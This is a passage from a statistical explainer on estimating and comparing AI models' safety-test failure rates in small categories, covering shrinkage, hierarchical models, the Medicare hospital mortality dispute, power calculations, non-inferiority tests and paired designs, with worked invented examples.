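The same problem affects intervals. If we treat the fitted prior as known, the 95% interval for illegal drugs is about 8% to 27%, which is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty about the prior. According to Morris (1977), *Interval estimation for empirical bayes generalizations of Stein's estimator*, few people used the James-Stein estimator at first, partly because it lacked intervals. Morris derived intervals from an uninformative prior, and in one application they were 37% shorter than the usual ones and still contained the true values more often than their nominal level. A full hierarchical model accounts for the uncertainty about the prior by averaging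 over all plausible spreads instead of choosing one.

### Hiding the category that is truly bad

Suppose the true failure rate for illegal drugs is 30%. With the weight fixed at 0.34, the shrunken estimate will average 17% over repeated tests. Its typical error will be 13.6 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for the raw rate. A developer who acts only on estimates above 20% would usually miss the problem.

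By the same calculation, with 20 attempts and this prior, the shrunken rate is the better estimate for categories with true rates between about 4% and 24%, and the raw rate is better outside that range. Shrinkage therefore makes estimates worse for very safe categories as well as very bad ones. If the model's true rate on biological weapons is 1%, its shrunken estimate will average about 7%, so a successful mitigation in that category will be hard to see.

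The prior also affects the probability that a category is bad. Six failures in 20 give an 89% probability that the true rate is above 20% with a uniform prior, but about 25% with the fitted prior. Most of that difference comes from assuming that the illegal drugs category is typical of the group, which is the point in dispute.

### The dispute over hospital death rates

Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, has faced this objection in a case with far more data. In 2007, it began publishing individual hospitals' 30-day death rates for heart attack patients on the website Hospital Compare, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Some hospitals treated only a few heart attacks a year, so their raw rates were very unstable. Medicare used a model that shrank every hospital's rate towards the national average.

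Silber (2019), in *When Public Reporting Misleads the Public*, describes the published figure as approximately

weight × observed deaths + (1 − weight) × deaths expected at a typical hospital

The weight on a hospital's own results was about 0.05 for the smallest fifth of hospitals and generally below 0.5 even for very large ones. Almost all small hospitals therefore looked average, and the public could no longer see the raw rates.

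Shrinking small hospitals' death rates towards the average is reasonable if those hospitals are, on average, like the others. Earlier research had generally found that small hospitals had higher death rates, even after adjusting for the patients' condition. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) checked the model against data on 208,157 heart-attack patients in 3,629 hospitals. The model significantly underestimated death rates at small hospitals, and adding each hospital's number of heart-attack patients significantly improved its predictions.

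No single small hospital's data could have revealed the error. Suppose 100 hospitals each had ten patients and a true death rate of 20%, while the national rate was 15%. If the model gave each hospital's own rate a weight of 0.05, it would predict about 15.25% for each on average. One or two deaths among ten patients would be consistent with that prediction. But across all 1,000 patients there would be about 200 deaths instead of the predicted 152 or so, a difference of about four standard errors.

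George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, argue from real data that treating small hospitals as having average risk "is a mistake". They also argue that shrinkage can do harm, contrary to common belief. It improves noisy estimates only if its targets are appropriate, and a normal prior pulls estimates strongly towards its target even when that target is wrong.

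George and colleagues' own model let the target depend on the number of patients. They fitted it to two years of Medicare records and kept another six months to check its predictions. In the simplest version, each doubling of a hospital's volume went with about 7% lower odds of death, with little uncertainty around that figure. The original model had attributed the higher raw death rates at small hospitals almost entirely to sicker patients, because it had no way to attribute them to the hospitals. They do not claim that low volume causes the deaths.

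Ash and colleagues, a committee of statisticians advising Medicare, defended shrinkage itself. A hospital with two heart-attack patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, while its true rate is very unlikely to be outside 5% to 25%, so they argued that publishing the raw rate would be a mistake. They also argued that it is appropriate for shrinkage to greatly reduce the reported variation when true differences are small.

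The committee recommended, as a top priority, that Medicare evaluate targets based on hospital characteristics, but it was cautious about using volume. A target set by bad small hospitals would make a good one look worse. Low volume might also result from earlier poor care, or reflect patients who were sicker in ways the records missed.

Both sides accepted some form of shrinkage but disagreed about what value to shrink the rates towards. I don't think the committee's cautions adequately address the evidence that small hospitals as a group did worse than the model predicted, but those cautions do matter for choosing a replacement target.

 

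### Better targets, caps and heavier tails

The hospital case suggests shrinking each category towards a prediction based on known features instead of the overall average. For a safety table, these features could include the category's rate in earlier models, the severity of its prompts or whether it has a dedicated classifier. If comparable models had failed on biological weapons 1% of the time, using 1% as the target with the same weight would give an estimate of 0.7% after zero observed failures, instead of 7%. The developer should choose the features before seeing the results, because features chosen afterwards can produce a target that makes a bad category look ordinary.

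A developer with many cells can also repeat the check that exposed the hospital model's error, though ten categories are too few for it to be much use. If cells in less common languages are smaller and have higher failure rates, their rates will be understated when all cells are shrunk towards one average. The developer can detect this by adding up the predictions for those cells and comparing the total with new test results, even if each cell is too small to check separately.

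Another safeguard, which Efron and Morris call limited translation, is to cap how far any cell's estimate may move. They designed it to protect individual cells while keeping most of the total improvement. In one version for the baseball data, no estimate could move more than 0.68 standard errors from the player's observed average. This reduced the maximum expected squared error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 and kept 80% of the improvement from shrinkage. Clemente's estimate rose from .290 to .351, close to the .346 he went on to achieve.

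The cap increases the error when an extreme result is mostly luck. Munson had the largest error under every method. After his poor start, full shrinkage predicted .244 and the capped version .218, but he hit .316 for the rest of the season. In the invented table, a cap of one standard error, calculated at the 10% average, would be 6.7 percentage points. The estimate for illegal drugs could then fall no lower than 23%, and the cap would not change the other nine estimates.

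A prior with heavier tails has a similar effect without a fixed cap, because it allows for the occasional category that is very different from the rest. George and colleagues suggest replacing the normal with a Cauchy or *t* distribution. Ash and colleagues calculated that a *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom shrinks results within two standard errors of the average almost exactly as much as a normal prior does. It shrinks results further out less than a normal prior would, and it moves very extreme ones by a roughly constant amount.

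Six failures in 20 attempts is about 2.8 standard errors from the average on the log-odds scale, so a heavier-tailed prior would move the estimate for illegal drugs somewhat less towards the average. But a category with a true rate of 30% has a 24% chance of producing four failures or fewer in 20 attempts. Four failures is only about 1.5 standard errors from the average, where heavier tails make almost no difference.

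The simplest safeguard is to print the raw and shrunken rates side by side, with the counts. For illegal drugs, the entry would show 6 failures in 20, an observed rate of 30%, a shrunken rate of 17%, the target, and the weight of 0.34. Readers who doubt that illegal drugs belongs with the other nine categories could then start from the raw count and apply a different prior. Ash and colleagues stopped short of recommending that Medicare publish exact patient numbers for small hospitals because those numbers could identify individuals in some circumstances, but counts of test prompts rarely carry that risk.

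## How does a hierarchical model read the whole table at once?

Shrinking each category's rate towards an average uses only one count per category. Testers usually have more information, because they run several model versions, often in several languages and on the same prompts. A hierarchical model estimates the effects of model version, language and prompt together, along with how much the categories differ.

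### The terms of the model

The model works with the log-odds of failure, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because log-odds can take any value while a rate must stay between 0% and 100%. A 10% failure rate has log-odds of −2.2, and a 30% rate has log-odds of −0.85. For a single attempt, the model is

log-odds of failure = baseline + version + category + language + prompt + (version × category)

The old version serves as the reference, so its version and version × category terms are zero. For the new version, these terms have the following meanings:

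- **Version** is the average change from the old version across all categories.
- **Category** is how much more often both versions fail in one category than in a typical one. It covers real weaknesses as well as harder prompts and stricter grading.
- **Language** does the same for each language.
- **Prompt** gives every prompt its own difficulty, which accounts for repeated attempts at the same request. If both versions run the same prompts, much of this difficulty cancels out of the comparison between them.
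- **Version × category** is the extra change in one category beyond the average change.

This model describes Anthropic's 112 combinations of policy area and language with only 16 category effects and seven language effects. It assumes that a language multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor in every category. If an AI model fails on illegal drugs in only one language, the equation also needs a category × language term. Without one, the fit would spread those failures over the whole category and the whole language.

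The model treats each set of effects as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with a separate standard deviation for each set. The standard deviation of the version × category effects is σ. If σ is 0.1, the change in odds for about 95% of categories is within a factor of 1.2 of the average change. The factor is 2.7 if σ is 0.5 and 7.1 if σ is 1.

Nobody knows σ in advance, so it needs a prior too. A common choice is the half-normal, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. With a scale of 0.5, it gives a 95% probability that σ is below about 1. The data then update this prior. If the categories changed by similar amounts, small values of σ become more probable and the model pools the categories more strongly.

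### From the fit to a probability

Software fits the model by drawing thousands of sets of values for all the terms from their joint posterior distribution. In each set, the change in a category's log-odds is the version effect plus that category's version × category effect. The probability that the category got worse is the share of sets in which this sum is above zero.

Suppose the old version in the invented example had 15 failures in 200 attempts, including one on illegal drugs, and the new version had 20 failures. The table compares two analyses of the change. One uses only each category's own data, and the other uses the half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5.

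| Category | Old failures in 20 | New failures in 20 | Probability it got worse, alone | Probability it got worse, pooled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Illegal drugs | 1 | 6 | 97% | 79% |
| Surveillance | 1 | 2 | 70% | 71% |
| Sexual content | 2 | 3 | 67% | 71% |
| Fraud, extremism, election manipulation | 2 | 2 | 50% | 68% |
| Cyberattack, hate | 1 | 1 | 50% | 68% |
| Self-harm | 2 | 1 | 30% | 65% |
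| Biological weapons | 1 | 0 | 24% | 65% |

These figures are approximate. They use a normal approximation for each change, with half a failure and half a safe response added to every count, and they leave out language and prompt effects.

With pooling, the probability that the illegal drugs category got worse falls from 97% to 79%, because the other nine categories show little sign of change. The same fit gives a 66% probability that it got worse by more than the average category did, and a 21% probability that its odds of failure at least doubled. A developer deciding what to fix may care more about these two figures than about the probability of any increase.

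The pooled model gives a 68% probability that hate got worse, even though hate had one failure in each version. The nine categories other than illegal drugs had 14 failures in each version, so almost all of this apparent worsening comes from illegal drugs. Its six failures raise the estimated average change, which raises the estimate for every category with few test cases. That would be sensible if retraining had made the AI model more permissive in general, but misleading if something had gone wrong only with drug requests.

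### Why model the change instead of the level

Each of Anthropic's multi-turn categories has its own rubric, and the company warns against comparing their levels. Pooling the levels would make that comparison. A category with a strict rubric would look safer than its own data suggest, and one with a lenient rubric would look worse.

Modelling the change between versions avoids much of this problem. If a strict rubric triples the odds of a failing grade for both versions, that factor is part of the category term and cancels when one version's log-odds are subtracted from the other's. A developer can therefore estimate each category's level separately, with a wide prior, and pool only the version × category effects.

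The cancellation is exact only if the rubric multiplies the odds by the same factor for both versions, and false alarms prevent that. If the true failure rate doubles from 5% to 10% in two categories, the true odds rise by a factor of 2.1 in each. In a category whose grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the reported rate rises from 6.4% to 10.8%, and the reported odds rise by a factor of 1.8. In a category whose grader has the same sensitivity but 80% specificity, the reported rate rises from 23.5% to 27%, and the reported odds rise by a factor of only 1.2. Pooling would treat the difference between these factors as real or as chance, even though the true changes are identical.

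Both versions also need the same category definitions, prompts, rubric and grader, or a change in the test would appear as a change in the model.

### The argument that pooling replaces corrections

Multiple-comparison corrections raise the evidence needed to flag an estimate but leave the estimate itself unchanged. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) argue in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* that it is better to adjust the estimates. They rarely believe that two groups are exactly equal, so they see little point in controlling how often a test wrongly finds a difference.

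They worry instead about sign errors and magnitude errors. A sign error is a claim that something went up when it went down. A magnitude error is a claim that a small effect is large, or that a large one is close to zero. Small samples make both more likely, because only a large estimate can reach statistical significance when the standard error is large.

Their algebra shows how pooling guards against these errors. Suppose that each group's estimate has a standard error of *s* and that the true values have a standard deviation of σ. Pooling multiplies the difference between two groups by σ²/(σ² + *s*²), but it multiplies the uncertainty in that difference only by the square root of the same fraction. The *z*-score, which is the difference divided by its uncertainty, therefore becomes

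pooled *z* = unpooled *z* / √(1 + *s*²/σ²)

If the standard error is twice the spread of the true values, a difference needs an unpooled *z* of about 4.4 to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 after pooling. If the two are equal, it needs about 2.8. When the true differences are much larger than the standard error, pooling changes almost nothing. The Bonferroni threshold depends on the number of tests, regardless of how similar the groups are.

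Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with eight New Jersey high schools that tested coaching for the SAT, a college admissions exam. The schools' separate estimates ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 28, with standard errors of 9 to 18 points. After pooling, the estimated gains ranged from 5 to 11 points. The researchers then simulated 1,000 sets of results with similar standard errors and compared all 28 pairs of schools in each set.

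| Spread of true effects | Method | Comparisons significant | Of those, correct sign |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 5 points | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Hierarchical model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Hierarchical model | 3% | 96% |

With a spread of 5 points, separate estimates produced at least one significant comparison in 47% of the simulations, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model. The drawback is that the hierarchical model produces far fewer significant comparisons overall, including correct ones.

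Pooling can also find more differences than a correction does. When applied to average mathematics scores across US states, a hierarchical model identified more differences with confidence than a false discovery rate correction did. The true differences between states were large compared with the standard errors. Safety tables with 20 attempts per cell are usually more like the eight schools, where the true differences are small compared with the standard errors.

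A later simulation shows how this changes magnitude errors. Gelman's *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) simulated a million true effects whose spread was half the standard error of each estimate. Of the ordinary 95% intervals, 7.4% excluded zero. In those cases, the estimates averaged 2.45 in size while the true effects averaged 0.56, and 14% of the estimates had the wrong sign. Only 62 of the million Bayesian intervals excluded zero, but in those cases the estimates averaged 0.95 and the true effects averaged 0.97.

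### When the argument fails

These simulations drew the true effects from the same bell curve that the model assumed. Gelman acknowledges that the prior and the model of the data must both be correct. A critical blog post, *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations*, objects that the concern about multiple testing disappears only if some prior accounts for it. That describes the method fairly, but a prior whose spread is estimated from the data is easier to defend than one chosen by hand.

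Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, tested the claim more severely. They simulated 2,016 scenarios with 100 datasets each, varying the number of groups, the sample size, the spread of the true values and how unequal the groups were in size. They also gave some pairs of groups exactly the same true value so they could count false alarms. In about 73% of the scenarios, the probability of at least one false alarm was above 5%. Even slightly unequal group sizes raised that probability. The hierarchical model never had a higher rate of false alarms than separate estimates did.

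The 73% depends on which scenarios the researchers chose, many of which had large samples or widely spread groups, where the model hardly pools. It also measures an error that Gelman considers unimportant. But a developer who announces that one category has worsened probably cares about false alarms, so the result is a good reason not to assume that a hierarchical model limits them to 5%.

Ogle and colleagues propose an index of pooling strength that runs from 0 for separate estimates to 1 for a single shared estimate. In their simulations, the false-alarm probability fell to 5% once the index reached roughly 0.5 to 0.65, depending mainly on the number of groups and whether they were equal in size. Smaller samples generally pooled more strongly. A table with 20 attempts in every cell is therefore more likely to reach that threshold than one with thousands per cell, but uneven cell sizes make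 this less certain.

The model must also include every comparison that the tester looked at. Suppose the developer fitted the model to only the three categories in the invented data whose failures rose: illegal drugs, surveillance and sexual content. The probability that illegal drugs got worse would be about 95% instead of 79%, because the model would estimate the average change from categories selected because their failures rose.

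Gelman later worried about this kind of selection. In the post *In one of life's horrible ironies* (Gelman, 2014), he mentions the 2012 paper alongside a newer one and says he now spends "lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons". The newer paper, *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013), argues that researchers can have a multiple-comparisons problem even if they run only one analysis. If they would have grouped, excluded or compared the data differently after seeing different results, the one analysis they ran was chosen from many.

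Gelman (2017) still recommends the earlier approach of putting all the comparisons into one hierarchical model instead of picking a few and adjusting their p-values. The two positions are compatible, because the model accounts for the comparisons it contains but not for choices made outside it. *"The" multiple comparisons problem* (2016), a statistician's reply, separates the analyst's problem from the reader's. Bayesian inference helps analysts reach sensible beliefs from all their data, but doesn't automatically help readers who see only the results that someone chose to publish. Outsiders reading a system card usually see only such selected results.

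### Hierarchical models in AI testing

The UK AI Security Institute has released software for fitting hierarchical models to AI test results. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it particularly for tests with fewer than 20 data points, since it can cost hundreds of dollars to run a single agent task, which requires the model to carry out several steps, often with tools.

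One example uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The pooled estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, almost the same as the raw scores. The overall score changed more. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them were reasoning questions, but the hierarchical model's overall estimate was midway between the two domain scores.

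Another example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The hierarchical model moved the scores slightly towards each other and gave wider error bars. It found differences similar to those from conventional tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of *HiBayES*. The smallest benchmark had 257 questions, so pooling had little to correct.

The example with the least data used GAIA, a set of 165 agent tasks, with ten repeats per task and model. Most tasks either always passed or always failed. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, predicted the results better than one that assumed simple binomial variation. This supports using a beta-binomial model for safety tests in which a few prompts cause most of the failures. But the dataset had 11,650 observations, so data were scarce only for individual tasks.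 None of the three examples tests whether pooling improves the estimate for a category with 20 attempts.

Luettgau and colleagues suggest a rule that could mislead readers of small cells, which is to conclude that two models perform equally well if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. With two failures in 20, the Bayesian interval runs from 3% to 30%. With 500 in 5,000, it runs from about 9% to 11%, entirely inside the first. By this rule, the two rates would be equivalent, although the small cell's true rate could be more than twice the large cell's. Calculating the probability that the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance is safer.

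*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) groups subdomains such as Python and C++ into domains such as coding, and shares information only within a domain. It treats law and coding as independent, because failures in one are weak evidence about the other.

Within domain *i*, each subdomain's success rate comes from a shared Beta distribution:

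success rate ~ Beta(*μᵢνᵢ*, (1 − *μᵢ*)*νᵢ*)

Here *μᵢ* is the expected success rate for the domain, and *νᵢ* is the number of attempts that the prior counts as. Both have priors of their own. The assessor gives a range of priors instead of choosing one, and the method computes the lowest and highest results that the range allows.

The ranges for *a* and *b* need care. In one worked example, the assessor believes that reliability is between 80% and 90%, and the paper turns this into a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior on *μᵢ* with *a* from 8 to 18 and *b* from 2 to 4. These ranges also allow *a* = 8 with *b* = 4, which gives a mean of 67%, so the prior is vaguer than the assessor intended.

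The paper's data also show why belonging to the same domain may not be enough. Both of its reasoning benchmarks test reading comprehension, but GPT-4o scored 91% on BoolQ and only 55% on RACE-H, where three other models scored 82% to 86%. Suppose GPT-4o had answered only 20 RACE-H questions, 11 of them correctly. A prior centred on 90% and worth 30 to 100 attempts would have raised its estimate from 55% to between 76% and 84%, hiding most of the weakness.

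### Should biological weapons borrow strength from hate speech?

Pooling depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the tester has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect any particular category's rate to be higher or lower than the rest. The rates themselves can still differ.

Exchangeability looks like the wrong assumption for failure rates on biological weapons and hate speech. Developers often add extra safeguards against requests about biological weapons, the prompts for that category require specialist knowledge, and the two rubrics use different criteria. A tester who expects a lower rate for biological weapons before running any attempts is not treating the two categories as exchangeable.

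The assumption is easier to defend for changes between versions, because both categories depend partly on the model's general tendency to refuse, and retraining can shift that tendency across categories. But a developer who added new biology training data or replaced the biology classifier has a specific reason to expect the biology rate to change differently.

In the invented table, the choice of which categories to pool affects the biological weapons result more than that category's own data do. The probability that the category got worse is 24% when estimated alone, 65% when pooled with all nine others, and about 48% when only illegal drugs is left out of the pool. The developer can't calculate which figure to use, because one failure against none is too little evidence to show whether biological weapons follow the other categories.

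One remedy is for the developer to group related categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattack under dangerous capabilities and hate and extremism under harmful speech, and give each group its own average change. Categories would still share information across groups, but less than within them. With ten categories, each group would have only two to four members, which is too few to estimate the spread within a group well, so the priors would largely determine the result.

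Another remedy is a category-level predictor, which does for the version × category effects what a better target does for shrinkage:

version × category ~ Normal(*b* × *x*, σ)

Here *x* could be 1 for categories whose classifier changed and 0 for the others, and the fit estimates *b*. The estimates for categories with the same *x* then move towards a shared prediction. Gelman and colleagues recommend including such predictors in real analyses. But if only one category has a new classifier, *b* can take whatever value fits that category, and the other categories have almost no effect on its estimate except through the prior on *b*. That may be right for biological weapons, but the estimate will be as uncertain as one based on that category's few test cases alone.

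Choosing the groups or predictors after seeing the results would be another of Gelman and Loken's forking paths.

### Checking the fit and the prior

A posterior predictive check tests whether a fitted model could plausibly have produced the observed table. The tester simulates many tables from the fitted model and compares a chosen feature of them with the same feature of the real table. Under the beta-binomial fit to the new version's results, about 29% of simulated tables have at least one category with six or more failures, so the result for illegal drugs is no reason to reject that model.

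It isn't strong support either, because equal rates of 10% would also produce such a category in 11% of tables. Ten small cells contain too little data to distinguish between these models.

Checks are more useful when they target a particular assumption, as the check on Medicare's small hospitals did. A developer who doubts that the biological weapons category belongs with the others could compare the predictions with results from earlier versions. Luettgau and colleagues mention posterior predictive checks but do not demonstrate them.

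Prior sensitivity is easier to examine because the developer can refit the model with different priors and report the results together. The table shows these results for illegal drugs. The first *HiBayES* example uses a scale of 0.1 for differences between domains.

| Prior on σ | Probability it got worse | Probability its odds at least doubled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 75% | 9% |
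| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 79% | 21% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 80% | 27% |
| No pooling | 97% | 86% |

The probability of any worsening barely depends on the scale, but the probability of a large worsening triples between the first row and the third. In the *HiBayES* example, thousands of answers easily outweighed the narrow prior. With 20 attempts per cell, using the same prior is close to assuming that every category changed by the same amount.

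The largest gap in the table is between the results with and without pooling. A developer who reports a 79% probability without saying that it assumes exchangeable changes omits the most important assumption.

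## How large a change could a small cell miss, and what further testing would settle it?

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in extremism between GPT-5.6 Sol and the model it replaced. If each version faced 53 conversations, the smallest number that fits the scores, unsafe responses rose from three to five. Fisher's test gives that change a p-value of 0.72. If Sol had given ten unsafe responses, the p-value would still have been 0.07. Sol would have needed at least eleven, a rate of 21%, for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

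Combining the Wilson intervals for the two rates gives a 95% interval for the change, from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of 15. The data are compatible with both a moderate improvement and a large deterioration.

### Power

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a real change of a given size has occurred. Researchers often treat 80% as the minimum, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which examines comparisons between language-processing systems. For a failure rate that changes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power with roughly this many attempts per version:

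*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With 53 attempts per version and a starting rate of 6%, the new rate would have to reach about 25% for the test to detect the change 80% of the time. The test would detect a doubling to 12% only about 19% of the time, and a tripling to 18% about half the time. If the set really has 159 conversations, the rate detectable at 80% power falls to about 15%.

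Margins of error combine in the same way, so the margin on the difference between two independent results is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The table uses Anthropic's multi-turn results without a system prompt and treats Anthropic's margins as 95% margins.

| Test | Fable 5.1, appropriate | Mythos 5, appropriate | Difference, with 95% interval | Change detectable 80% of the time |
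|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicide and self-harm | 60% ± 14 | 54% ± 14 | +6 (−14 to +26) | 28 points |
| Child safety | 84% ± 6 | 89% ± 5 | −5 (−13 to +3) | 11 points |

Anthropic calls the two models comparable on suicide and self-harm and says the child safety results are within the margin of error. Neither statement rules out a decline of 13 or 14 points. Detecting a true difference between 54% and 60% would take about 1,070 conversations per model.

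Detecting a change in rare failures takes far larger tests. Kaur simulated how often eight public test sets would detect a halving of the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The smallest set, with 250 prompts, detected it 14.9% of the time, and the largest, with 2,100, detected it 59.3% of the time. The rate was 22.6% for AdvBench, with 520 prompts, and 18.7% for HarmBench, with 400. Reaching 80% would take 3,679 prompts per version with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided one. When the failure rate started at 8%, half of the test sets were large enough.

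Kaur assumed the starting rates, and the sets measure different things (one tests over-refusal, for example). The results still show that comparing two versions is much harder than bounding the rate for one. A run on AdvBench with no failures is good evidence against a 1% failure rate, but a comparison using the same 520 prompts would usually fail to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

A power calculation should use a size of change that would matter in practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) warns against calculating power at the observed difference and then using it to argue that a ranking is true or false. For a single comparison, that calculation only restates the p-value.

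### Showing that a category has not become much worse

To claim that a category is no worse, a developer needs a non-inferiority test. Before collecting data, the developer chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate. The new version passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase is below the margin.

Suppose the margin for extremism is 5 points. The August result fails the non-inferiority test because the upper end of its interval is 15 points. If both versions truly fail in 6% of conversations, the test needs about 350 conversations per version for an 80% chance of passing. With 350 each, 21 failures for the old version and 24 for the new one would give an upper end of 4.5 points, so the new version would pass. With 28 failures for the new version, the interval would run from −1.8 to +5.8 points. That result would show neither a significant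 increase nor non-inferiority, and the developer would need more data.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show how much the choice of release rule matters. In one example, an update lowers a score by 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10. A rule that releases the update unless the test detects harm would release it 56% of the time. A non-inferiority rule, which releases the update only if the test shows that any drop is within the tolerance, would release it 0.08% of the time.

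Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the "no detected harm" rule more likely to release a harmful update. In a simulation with 512 examples per category, one category fell slightly further than the tolerance allowed. That rule released the update in 92.7% of trials with one category and 99.7% with 32, because the Bonferroni correction requires stronger evidence to flag harm when there are more categories. The non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6% of the 32-category trials. It needs no Bonferroni correction because an unsafe update must pass in every category, including the one where it is unsafe.

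But safe updates often fail too. If a safe update has an independent 80% chance of passing in each of ten categories, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising its chance of passing all ten to 80% would take roughly twice as many attempts in each category. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on recognising handwritten digits, every run kept the old model because the test had too little data.

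For example, *Stateful CARS* (2026), a paper on AI agents that must follow policies, re-ran the same 15 tasks in six variants with a margin of 0.10 on the reward. Four variants failed only because their intervals were wider than the margin, and the paper calls these failures "not evidence of harm". In two runs of one configuration, the reward rose by 0.133 in one and fell by 0.133 in the other.

Choosing the margin is partly a judgement about harm. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia, which used a margin of 8 points. The observed difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval of −3.8 to +3.9, so the trial demonstrated non-inferiority. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points to compare decision models and recommends a smaller one where a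 wrong action is much worse than a review. For biological weapons, a 5-point margin would be much too wide if the old failure rate were 1%, because the rate could rise almost sixfold and still pass. A 1-point margin would be more sensible, but it would take about 1,550 attempts per version.

### Running both versions on the same prompts

When both versions are tested on the same prompts, McNemar's test compares them using only the prompts where their results differ. If neither version is worse overall, each difference is equally likely to go either way. The two-sided p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

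In the invented table, illegal drugs went from one failure in 20 prompts to six. If the new version failed the same prompt as the old one, five prompts changed, all for the worse, and McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.06. If the new version passed that prompt, six got worse and one got better, and the p-value is 0.125. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives 0.09. McNemar's test can't reach the 5% level unless at least six prompts change, so pairing can't make up for a cell this small.

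In larger tests the saving is substantial. Let *r* be the correlation between the two versions' results on the same prompt. The variance term in the sample-size formula becomes

*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2*r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Detecting a rise from 6% to 11% takes about 480 prompts per version when the two sets are independent. It takes about 250 when both versions get the same prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.5. Across 40 real comparisons between open models, Kotawala found that the paired design needed fewer prompts than Miller's formula for independent samples, by a median factor of 2.15.

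Pairing doesn't remove the problem of related prompts. In one comparison of two models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, Kotawala first calculated that 432 questions would be enough. But the difference between the models came mostly from particular subjects, and accounting for that raised the requirement to 13,621.

The choice of shared prompts can also favour one version. OpenAI built its challenging set from cases that were difficult for its existing models, so the set may miss weaknesses that only the new model has. This could make the new model look better than it is.

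### A follow-up for illegal drugs

The original test of the illegal drugs category was too small to reliably detect even a large increase. If the true rate had risen from 5% to 30%, Fisher's test with 20 attempts per version would have reached significance only about 45% of the time.

The follow-up needs new prompts, written or sampled without looking at which earlier ones failed. The first six failures made the developer suspicious, so counting them again would let the same chance effects distort the second result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the equivalent point about prompt tuning. The best-scoring prompt tends to do worse on new data, so the paper uses separate test items for the final estimate. For illegal drugs, the developer should expect a lower failure rate in the follow-up, and the shrunken estimate of 17% is a reasonable figure to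 plan with.

For a 95% margin of 5 points around 17%, the number of attempts is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.17 × 0.83 / 0.05² ≈ 217

or about 220 independent attempts. If 37 of them failed, the Wilson interval would be 12% to 22%. The category would then be worse than the 10% average, though far from the original 30%. If 22 failed, the interval would be 7% to 15%, and the earlier result would look like mostly bad luck. Related prompts would raise the requirement: with five samples per request and a within-request correlation of 0.5, the developer would need about 660 attempts.

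These attempts estimate the new version's rate. To learn whether the category got worse, the developer also needs to run the old version on the new prompts, because one failure in 20 gives only a very rough estimate of the old version's rate. The table gives the approximate power with 220 prompts per version if the new rate is 17%.

| Old version's true rate | Power, separate prompts | Power, same prompts, correlation 0.5 |
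|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 98% | >99% |
| 8% | 82% | 98% |
| 10% | 58% | 85% |
| 12% | 32% | 56% |

With shared prompts, 220 test cases are enough to detect a doubling from about 8%. A test of that size would often miss a rise from 12%, so a developer who cares about a change that small needs a larger one.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Few developers can run a large follow-up in every category. Neyman allocation, a standard method in survey sampling, divides a budget among categories to estimate an overall average as precisely as possible. Each category gets attempts in proportion to its weight in that average times the standard deviation of its results, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for pass-or-fail grades. When the cost per attempt varies by category, the method also divides by the square root of that cost.

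The true rates are unknown, and substituting rates from small cells can cause large errors. The table divides 1,000 new attempts among the invented categories, with each category counting equally in the average. Totals may differ slightly because of rounding.

| Category | Equal split | Neyman, observed rates | Neyman, shrunken rates | Severity and follow-up first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biological weapons | 100 | 0 | 84 | 300 |
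| Illegal drugs | 100 | 172 | 126 | 220 |
| Sexual content | 100 | 134 | 108 | 60 |
| Fraud, extremism, surveillance, election manipulation | 100 each | 112 each | 101 each | 60 each |
| Cyberattack, self-harm, hate | 100 each | 82 each | 93 each | 60 each |

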